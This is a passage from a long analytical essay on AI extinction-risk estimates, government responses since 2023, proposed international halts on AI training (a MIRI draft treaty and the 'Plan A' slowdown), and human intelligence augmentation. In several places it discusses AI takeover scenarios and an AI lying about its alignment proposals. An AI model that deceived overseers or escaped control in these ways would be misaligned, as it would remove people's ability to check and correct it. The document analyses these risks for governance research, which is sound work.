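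How much the political mistake should matter depends on whether it has a common cause with the technical pessimism. For the near-certain pessimist in the halt calculation, raising the chance of a halt from 1% to 5% lowers the estimate by only about two percentage points, because the news gives that person no evidence about alignment. Another person might give a 90% chance to a whole pessimistic picture of the world, in which doom is 95% likely, and 10% to a rival picture in which it is 30% likely, for an overall estimate of 88.5%. If the events of 2023 had a 5% chance of happening in the pessimistic picture and a 50% chance in the rival one, this person's confidence in the pessimistic picture should fall to about 47%, which lowers their estimate of doom to about 61%.

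The same news can justify a drop of two points or nearly twenty-eight, so the dispute is mostly about how the pessimists came to expect so little of governments.

The technical and political parts of Yudkowsky's picture were linked. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described the scenario he tended to imagine as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team has some deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows in weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate AI in that world, since it would look like an academic hobby until just before the end. Instead, large companies have sold steadily better AI to the public for years. This is evidence against a technical part of the picture as well as the political part, so people who held it should have lowered their estimates by more than the formula for a halt gives.

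The link is much weaker for the claim that alignment is hard, because an AI with slightly wrong goals could be just as dangerous even if it came from a famous company after ten years of newspaper coverage. Kokotajlo had long expected big companies to race in plain view, and he said in 2023 that progress was almost exactly on the trend of a scenario he had written earlier, which ended in an AI takeover in 2027. He had misjudged the public but forecast the technology well, so it would be strange to discount both forecasts equally.

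A reader of the Forum essay offered some reasons for the mistake. Many people in the field lived around San Francisco and had a libertarian distrust of government. They avoided politics because they thought it made people reason badly. They saw the problem as a technical one, and they expected AI to improve too fast for governments to matter. Only the last reason is a belief about AI. The others would lead people to neglect governments without making them wrong about alignment. The reader also suggested making the quality of governance an explicit input to catastrophe estimates, which is a good idea because it would at least show which part of an estimate had failed.

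Someone who had once spent years recruiting for a secret research programme, largely on trust, replied to the critic who wanted a larger update. The respondent admitted to having been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. Some AI developments had since alarmed many people and changed the situation, and the respondent would now put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when no clear model supported it. But they thought it was still unclear how much pessimism had been warranted, since governments might yet do things that were useless or even catastrophically counterproductive.

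That reply concedes most of the point about method but keeps the point about outcomes, which seems about right for 2023. An executive order and a summit show that a government has noticed AI, but not that it will stop a company from building something dangerous.

The Forum essay's author granted that the world might act aggressively and still barely change the risk if the rules were badly designed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, had said he did not expect governments to adopt any system of tests that still works when an AI is trying to deceive the testers. The essay's author was more hopeful and gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. That deadline is still years away, but the essay's prediction that regulation would get stricter as AI improved has fared badly in Washington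 in recent years. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by somebody who helped develop the idea of company safety policies, complains that the current US administration opposed or revoked many of the developments that had looked promising for AI governance in 2024.

Carlsmith argues that evidence should generally move people towards the truth, so someone who thinks doom is unlikely but keeps getting more worried should suspect a mistake. By the same reasoning, pessimists about government would have strong reason to doubt their view if governments kept beating their expectations year after year. Governments did beat those expectations in 2023, but reversals followed that one good year.

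### Public opinion and the experts governments trust

Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk for many years, thought the public's reaction mattered less than either side believed. When asked whether polls had changed his mind about public support for a pause, he said they had a bit, but that what AI experts and companies were willing to sign had moved him more.

In Shulman's model, the public has always been afraid of new technology. That fear held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but both still exist. A country could also give up nuclear power and still coexist with one that kept it. AGI would be different, because the country that had it could outgrow all the others and perhaps disarm their militaries. Leaders who believe that the public's fears are mistaken, and that AI will bring a much better economy and protection from hated rivals, will not stop developing it.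 Shulman therefore gives the most weight to what experts say, meaning the people governments regard as experts.

He also thought that impressive AI frightens people in two ways. ChatGPT made an AI disaster easier to imagine, but it also made falling behind look worse. By his account, fear of falling behind had driven most government action up to then, such as limits on chip exports. Testing and monitoring were politically easier because they let governments learn more without giving anything up.

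The expert support he had in mind was the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which leading scientists and heads of AI companies signed. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman took its spirit to be that AI should go forward very fast while people watch for better evidence of danger and keep the ability to control it later. Many of the signatories opposed the open letter that asked for a pause. But the statement doesn't mention speed, so someone who wants an immediate ban could sign it as easily as someone who wants to win the race. It is evidence that the experts agreed about the danger, but not of what they would advise a president to do.

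If Shulman is right, the news Yudkowsky's friends brought him was of little value, because ordinary people were always likely to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then." Under Shulman's model, the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, which Kokotajlo had put at the top of his list, matter much more. The model also implies that good political news may not last, because a new government can choose new experts. *Have we already lost?* describes members of the current administration who believe that all of AI safety is a plot by Anthropic to capture its regulators. A longer list of worried scientists at Anthropic would probably not persuade them.

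Shulman's model may underestimate the public's influence. Politicians want to be re-elected, and if a technology is unpopular enough, that can change which experts they listen to. The later, more hopeful part of *Have we already lost?* includes the public's distrust of AI among its reasons for optimism, since voters in both American parties seem to want dangerous AI development to slow down. Their reasons are mostly power use and lost jobs, and rarely extinction. A commenter doubted that this helps, because the policies angry voters want may do nothing about extinction and could make it harder to pass policies that would. Both views could be right, because public anger makes it easier to pass some law about AI without making that law more likely to limit the development that could cause extinction.

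### Changes of mind since 2023

Some people have become more hopeful about governments without becoming hopeful overall. In *Today might be my last birthday*, from 2026, a writer turning 26 recalls having paid little attention to governments, assuming they could not be sane enough to step in. The writer abandoned that view because of the extinction statement, Hinton's decision to leave Google and speak out, prominent endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and better explanations of the problem. As a result, dozens of congressional offices have talked about the issue, and Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress, is working on it. This is close to what Shulman's model would predict, with respected experts getting politicians to listen. Yet the writer calls it the only good news, thinks six months to three years remain to convince everyone else, and wants a halt to general AI until it is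 safe to proceed.

*My AI vibes are shifting* reports a fall in the estimate from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. The reasons include public dislike of AI, the defeat of a proposed moratorium on AI regulation, and the strength of governments. The post argues that Tesla has no army and no company has replaced the East India Company, so perhaps governments can keep control of AI companies too. But of the post's eleven considerations, five point to less risk, three point to more and three are uncertain. A commenter asked how they added up to a fivefold cut, and it is hard to see how they do. The post took about half an hour to write, and its author said openly that the figures were vibes.

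Going from 5% to 1% divides the odds of doom by 5.2, whereas Kokotajlo's move from 85% to 70% divides them by 2.4 and the Forum respondent's move from 30% to 25% divides them by 1.3. By contrast, *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (Robins, 2026) reports a rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, which multiplies the odds by six. Kokotajlo's estimate was still 70 to 80% in 2025, so it had not fallen steadily after the good news of 2023.

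*Have we already lost?* concludes that we have not, but it describes the author's growing pessimism between 2024 and April 2026, without giving a figure. Several of the reasons are non-technical. The author had come to doubt that companies would keep their voluntary promises to stop scaling up their models if tests revealed certain dangers. Even Anthropic, which pioneered such promises, had loosened its policy. The US administration had also antagonised allies whose help an international agreement would need. However, government safety institutes had survived, and some had grown.

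The blogger Scott Alexander is more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies worked on safety only as much as normal business incentives require. The thirty-point difference therefore depends on how companies behave, though their effort has to work through technical research. He adds a 30% chance that, if humanity survives, something else permanently ruins its prospects, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war along the way. Together these come to 44%.

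If the United States decided it wanted a pause and approached China, Alexander thinks there would be a 15% chance of a well-designed one that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. The United States would have to decide this first, and if the chance of that were, say, 20%, the chance of a pause by this route would be 3%. He also thinks a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would make doom twenty percentage points less likely than a mediocre team in a hurry. Even if a pause delivered that whole benefit, a 3% chance of one would lower his estimate by only 0.6 percentage points.

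Warnings from inside the industry became much louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, quit his job and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a decade. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reported that the post had 156 million views. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, confirmed the post's claim. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These statements are a reason to think the danger is greater, but in Shulman's model they are also a reason to expect a better response, if governments still count such people as experts.

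The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety in 2026, right after winning a Fields Medal, and founded an institute where mathematicians can work on it. He admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the institute's advisory panel anyway because, if mathematicians could cut the risk by even 0.1 of a percentage point, that would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Tsimerman's choice of technical work is consistent with his view of a treaty if mathematics is where he can help most.

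Geoffrey Irving's estimate is the most informative of the recent ones, because he was chief scientist of the British institute that the Forum respondent had been about to join. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives an estimate of about 50% but does not claim that it is precise. It reflects basic disagreements about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He does name a non-technical condition, what people do over the next two to ten years, which he thinks will decide the outcome. He wants a pause now but gives no second estimate for a world that takes his advice.

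## An enforced international halt

In TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to all large training runs, the computations that produce AI models from data. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters used to train the most powerful AI and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for training an AI, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, members should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

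Yudkowsky wrote that he might allow one exception to the halt, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts talking or planning. He would drop the exception if it complicated matters. He thought the policy could start in the United States, provided China could see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

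### Pauses, off switches and slowdowns

The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI research had taken more than sixty years to get where it was, and he thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years.

MIRI has argued for an off switch, meaning the legal and technical ability to stop AI development, built before anyone decides to use it. A government that already knows where the chips are and has the power to turn them off could act within days, while other governments would first have to find them. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, calls this "building the brakes" in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, and he thinks the case for it is strong. People who disagree about the danger can agree on an off switch because it doesn't commit anyone to a halt. That also means it lowers the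 risk only if somebody uses it in time. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms gives a reason to doubt that everyone will ever agree it is time to use it.

A slowdown lets AI keep improving within limits. The most detailed proposal for one is Plan A, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan in a scenario where the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

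Under Plan A, the two governments forbid companies to let AI rapidly automate AI research, make them publish how they train their models, and let other companies and countries catch up. They also arrange to destroy new data centres if the deal breaks down. AI improves until it matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, then stops improving while vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Meanwhile the economy roughly doubles every year, so the plan would hardly feel like a slowdown.

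Kokotajlo discussed Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026. He put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under the plan, and he and his co-authors give something like it a 5 to 20% chance. In the formula for a halt, d1 is then 15% and h is between 5 and 20%. If his overall estimate is still 70%, the low end of what he said in 2025, d0 must be about 73% when h is 5%, and about 84% when h is 20%. Each further percentage point of h would lower his estimate by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

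He calls a complete shutdown "Plan S". His main objection is that it would eventually break down, and AI progress would then resume at full speed. He also thinks a secret project is more dangerous when everyone else has stopped. But he says he might switch to Plan S if it turned out to be politically easier and more stable.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the agreement's limits.

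The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses. Specialists count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

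The ban would have ruled out many models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of 2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They added the limit on further training because companies have already released many large models for anyone to download, and nobody can take those back.

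The draft measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, and owners of smaller clusters could keep using their chips remotely. Countries would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

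The threshold of 16 H100s fits the limits on training. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on a hidden one would be slow. Sixteen is also about the lowest threshold inspectors could hope to enforce. They could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

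New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

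Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, since running existing models would stay legal. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can make a cluster nearly useless for large training runs. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

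The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training models across scattered sites. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised uses remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to monitor many of them.

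A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can order a challenge inspection, which requires the country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage the chips, seize them or destroy them by military force, even in a country that never joined. The attacker has to state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

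This proposal is milder than the one in Yudkowsky's article, because most data centres could keep running the AI that people already use. The ban would also apply to militaries, but sensitive sites could get less intrusive inspections.

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it right away. They warned that once an AI can do much of AI research, governments will have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, so a halt beginning now would probably need some of these more intrusive controls on use.

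### Why the ceiling has to fall

A fixed cap on computing power would not stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years and about 14 million in fifteen.

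At that rate, the draft's limits would fail quickly if nobody lowered them. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. After fifteen years, sixteen H100s could train it in about four seconds.

Carlsmith cites the same research more precisely, giving a halving every eight months with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That uncertainty becomes very large over a long halt.

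| Time for the computation needed to halve | Reduction after 5 years | Reduction after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 20 times | 7,400 times |
| 8 months | 180 times | 5.9 million times |
| 5 months | 4,100 times | 69 billion times |

The figures for fifteen years should not be taken literally. The halt itself would probably slow the trend, since researchers need a lot of chips for their experiments and companies would employ fewer researchers. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, the reduction after fifteen years would be about fifteenfold, and a treaty could probably still work. However, Carlsmith notes that AI systems doing AI research could speed up the trend.

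Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials who lowered the ceiling on a steady schedule might get little warning of the next jump.

The ceiling also can't keep falling forever, because it would eventually reach ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible, which is a large part of why they want to restrict research as well as chips.

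### Whether states would join

The argument for a halt is that people are on course to build superintelligence before they know how to align it, and that a halt would give them time to find a safe way forward, whether through alignment research or by first making people more intelligent. A halt only works if the countries that matter take part.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, than the prisoner's dilemma it is often compared to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In his example, extinction is 50% likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if your rival does and 10% likely if neither rushes. Rushing is therefore better if your rival rushes. If your rival holds back, rushing gives you a 50% chance of a world led by your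 country, and holding back gives you a 90% chance of a shared one. If extinction is worth 0 and a world led by your country is worth 1, holding back is better when the shared world is worth more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

Leaders who believed those numbers should find that an easy choice. But leaders who put the risk of rushing at only 1% would hold back only if they valued sharing the world at least 99% as much as leading it, even if waiting removed all the risk. Carlsmith accepts that a government which doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever the others do. So the first obstacle to a halt is disbelief in the danger, which better inspections can't fix.

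Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with measures to build trust and share information. They expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. That is mostly a hope, although Carlsmith thinks critics focus too much on current politics and too little on how AI might change it. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars.

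China and the United States have different incentives to sign. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, notes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. By the same reasoning, the United States would be giving up a lead, which Scher and colleagues count as a disadvantage of their agreement. They thought in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo is less worried about the United States stopping first, because he thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow with it.

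The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, which shows that nearly every country can join an agreement of this kind. However, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but it might not survive even one failure of a halt on AI, because a single misaligned superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

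The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was more successful. Every member of the United Nations joined, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as the MIRI draft would deny them chips. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals fairly soon, whereas a government that wants superintelligence for its economy or army has no comparable substitute.

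Countries also have to stay in the agreement. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt that collapsed could leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo worries that if chips pile up during an agreement, companies might start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A calls for destroying the new data centres, and the MIRI draft allows the Council to cap chip production, but somebody would have to carry out either measure.

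### Whether anyone would see the cheating

Most AI chips are in data centres too big to hide, and governments could trace many of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

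A simpler calculation by Carlsmith is less comforting. If the leading project stops advancing and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The two estimates can both be right, because catching up with the leader is different from starting an intelligence explosion. But both depend heavily on how fast a small, isolated group could improve its algorithms, for which nobody has good evidence.

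Arms control offers encouraging precedents for controlling the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites worldwide with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. The precedent for biological weapons is much worse. The treaty banning them had no effective inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for many years while belonging to it.

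Large clusters of AI chips are expensive and need a lot of power, so inspectors can look for them much as they look for uranium enrichment plants. Research on algorithms is more like research on biological weapons, because a few people in an ordinary building may be able to do it.

The MIRI draft also has a weakness of its own, because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and those two countries are its only initial members. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies, satellites and whistleblowers, which the draft encourages, and might reasonably treat the veto as a sign of guilt. It would be simple to bar a country from voting on inspections of itself, but harder to get either government to accept that.

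### Whether research can be restrained

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private person comes up with it. Biologists meeting at Asilomar in 1975 agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept its weapons scientists employed in peaceful work, which might be a good model for AI researchers who lose their jobs in a halt. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that a measure is feasible but don't guarantee that it would work for AI.

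Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce a ban at home, as many already do for research on chemical and biological weapons. He is much less hopeful about governments checking on one another. States would need so much surveillance to be confident that no secret project existed anywhere that the surveillance itself would be frightening. He concludes that controls on chips could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years and perhaps much longer, but that a halt of several decades might be impossible because research is hard to restrain.

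How much a realistic halt should lower someone's estimate depends on how much they think alignment researchers could achieve during it. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first, so he could see a five-year halt as providing much of the benefit of a longer one. Yudkowsky thought the work might take thirty years, so for him a five-year halt would leave d1 close to d0. The most extreme pessimists would therefore be least reassured by a short halt, which is the kind that looks most achievable.

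Safety research causes a further problem. If inspectors must decide whether a new model is safe enough to build, they need to know how it works, and they might pass that information to their own governments. Carlsmith thinks this could seriously hinder cooperation between rivals. Plan A proposes publishing the research so that there is less to steal, but a secret project could then read it too. The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem by allowing only approved techniques, but safety researchers would then have little chance to study newer kinds of AI.

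### War, tyranny and lost benefits

A halt that relies on the threat of airstrikes could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force against weapons programmes, citing the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. They add that clear rules make it easier for everyone to see what would provoke an attack.

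Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, not a nuclear power that stayed out. The threat might work well against a small country, but carrying it out against Russia would be extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted that danger because he thought the alternative was certain death. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% has good reason not to accept it, because a halt could lower that risk by at most one percentage point.

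Plan A tries to make enforcement less violent. The United States and China would each be able to disable the other's new chips remotely, or would build new data centres where the other could destroy them without bloodshed. The Americans might build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. Kokotajlo's interviewer objected that a government might not dare to disable or destroy the chips if the whole economy depended on them. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen if the danger seemed small, but thought the world would still be better off after several slower years.

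Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. A national regulator can certify planes without building any, but no neutral regulator has authority over the United States and China. Under the MIRI draft, these two countries could amend the entire agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The two countries would also control who gets AI chips.

Scher and colleagues answer that power is already on course to become even more concentrated, since one to ten people might end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence. This reply is strong against anyone who expects companies to succeed at alignment. Kokotajlo, who is very worried about AI dictatorships, thinks a complete shutdown might be even better than Plan A at preventing them. Under a halt, though, governments would have new lists of chips and researchers, and some would probably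 abuse them. Carlsmith suggests independent oversight bodies and clauses that make powers expire. Such clauses are hard to combine with an indefinite halt unless members have to renew the halt regularly.

The last objection is that people would lose the benefits of more advanced AI, perhaps including cures for most diseases. They could still keep the AI they already have, and Kokotajlo thinks even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would, over the following twenty years, change the world about as much as the internet did. But some people would die who might have lived if safe superintelligence had come sooner.

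Carlsmith gives two estimates of the harm from delaying superintelligence by a year. If we care mainly about people alive today, the harm is the deaths of about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%. If we care mainly about humanity's whole future, it is the chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, which he assumes is 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers completely, delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year lowers the risk from AI by more than the relevant figure.

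For the near-certain pessimist, a thirty-year halt that lowered the risk from 98% to 50% would reduce it by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year, more than either yearly loss from delay. For somebody who puts the risk at 5%, even a halt that removed it entirely would reduce it by only 0.17 points a year. That is enough to justify waiting thirty years for the sake of future generations, but far too little for the sake of people alive now, about 1.8 billion of whom would die in the meantime at the current rate. A shorter halt could still make sense to that person if most of the reduction in risk came early.

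## Human intelligence augmentation as the way out of a halt

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Yudkowsky whether any level of global regulation would bring the risk of everybody dying below 90%. Yudkowsky said it depended on the exit plan, meaning what people would achieve during a halt to make it safe to end. He thought the halt might need to last only 15 years with a crash programme to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment, but said that even 15 years could be hard to get and that five would be a lot more manageable.

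Patel hadn't realised how much of Yudkowsky's hope rested on augmented humans. Yudkowsky replied that some other exit plan would do, but most of those he listed were also ways of improving people, such as training them to reason better, or uploading a brain and upgrading the simulation. The only plan that relied on people as they are was for the whole planet to prioritise alignment theory and interpretability, without running any AI powerful enough to kill everyone. He didn't believe this would work, because he had watched unaugmented people try to do alignment.

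### Why a slow exit makes the halt harsher

A longer halt is also a harsher one, because the compute ceiling has to keep falling. In the scenario Yudkowsky described to Patel, governments close the journals that publish AI research, and researchers go on swapping ideas by encrypted email. Later the ceiling reaches the graphics cards in people's homes, and eventually the police may be breaking into houses to look for underground AI researchers. He said he would really rather not live in that world, and that even these measures might not work. He also worried that a world without fast computers would never reach the good future that the halt was supposed to protect.

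A longer halt also has more chances to collapse. For simplicity, the table assumes that the halt is equally likely to collapse in any year, that a collapse means doom, and that the exit plan always works if it has time to finish. It gives the highest yearly chance of collapse that still meets each target. Patel had asked about a 90% risk, but Yudkowsky mostly described what it would take to have a 90% chance of winning.

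| Length of the exit plan | For a risk of 90% | For a risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 37% a year | 2.1% a year |
| 15 years | 14% a year | 0.7% a year |
| 30 years | 7.4% a year | 0.35% a year |

Patel's target is fairly easy to meet on these assumptions. A treaty that lasts about thirty years on average, roughly the record of the START treaties, has a yearly chance of collapse of around 3%. It would have an 86% chance of lasting through a five-year exit plan, 63% for a 15-year plan and 40% for a 30-year plan. But the exit plan may also fail. If it has even odds of working, the chance that the treaty lasts and the plan succeeds is half of each figure.

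Five years looks very short, because it has to cover both augmenting people and the alignment work they then do. Yudkowsky and Soares have since written that many augmented researchers would need a significant number of years, or decades, for the alignment work alone. Ending a halt this way within five years would require a treatment that works on adults almost immediately, followed by unusually fast research.

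### The argument for augmentation

The argument has three premises:

1. People of present ability can't reliably tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one.
2. Markedly more intelligent people could.
3. A person who becomes more intelligent starts with human motives, and an AI does not.

Yudkowsky told Patel that alignment has plenty of suggestions but "the verifier is broken". Anyone could ask GPT-4 for 10,000 proposals, but nobody could pick out the one that works, if there was one. He imagined an AI offering a proposal along with predictions about how the new system will behave while it is still too weak to kill anyone. The predictions all come true, so people make the system stronger, and then they die. He said effective altruists had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano and still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were honest humans. An AI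 might also lie. He therefore called it a nightmare application to ask AI to solve alignment, which is the way out of a halt in Kokotajlo's Plan A.

Patel objected that it is usually easier to check an answer than to find it. Yudkowsky said this is true when people can try the answer and see what happens, or when they already know what makes an answer good. He said neither condition holds for a superintelligence that kills everyone if the answer is wrong. He made an exception for interpretability, where people can see whether a result is right, and suggested offering $100 billion in prizes for it.

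Ten years of unresolved argument is evidence for the first premise, but we would also expect it in a small, young field with no superintelligence to study. One critic had been urging MIRI since 2011 to put enhancement before alignment research, but at the time MIRI thought it could solve alignment itself. The critic now suspects MIRI of being overconfident in the other direction, since nobody can be so sure this early how hard alignment is. Someone who doubts the premise could still want a halt, because even this critic puts the total chance of doom at 75%, based on a 50% chance that alignment fails and causes doom and a 50% chance of doom even if it succeeds.

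Yudkowsky and Soares make the fullest case for the second premise in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the example of alchemists, who couldn't tell the difference between believing they could turn lead into gold and knowing how, though the two ought to feel different. Scientists today also cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go, and humanity can usually tolerate that. Einstein needed far less evidence, working out general relativity from a few faint hints. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky has summed up his advice to humanity as "back off and augment". Asked how augmented people would solve alignment, he said that any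 group still needing his hints should "wait and augment harder".

This argument depends on people judging their own ideas well, and high intelligence doesn't guarantee that. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), the blogger tsvibt, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and strongly supports it, gathered the arguments against it. One is that alignment depends heavily on patience, humility and wisdom, which IQ tests measure poorly. A commenter there added that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none are doing anything about the risk from AI. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is an exception.

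Supporters answer that large numbers of geniuses would help. If one genius in a thousand has the necessary judgement, a programme that produces ten thousand geniuses will produce about ten people who have it. This answer is reasonable, but it requires a much bigger programme than one meant to produce a small team of brilliant researchers.

On the third premise, Yudkowsky told Patel that a project to augment humans starts with minds very similar to our own, many of which are already kind. He said drugs or other treatments might make some people psychotic, but others would notice, and the psychosis would make the people affected less capable. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" and note that the researchers would need only a modest enhancement. The enhanced researchers would still be far below superintelligence, and would only have to work out how to build a superintelligence that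 is aligned and stable.

The argument depends mostly on this third premise. If ordinary people can't check an alignment proposal from an AI, they can't check one from an augmented human either, so they would have to trust the person.

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather humanity pursue enhancement, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. On the book's website, they call augmentation the most promising of several ways out of a halt that deserve investment.

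### Embryo selection

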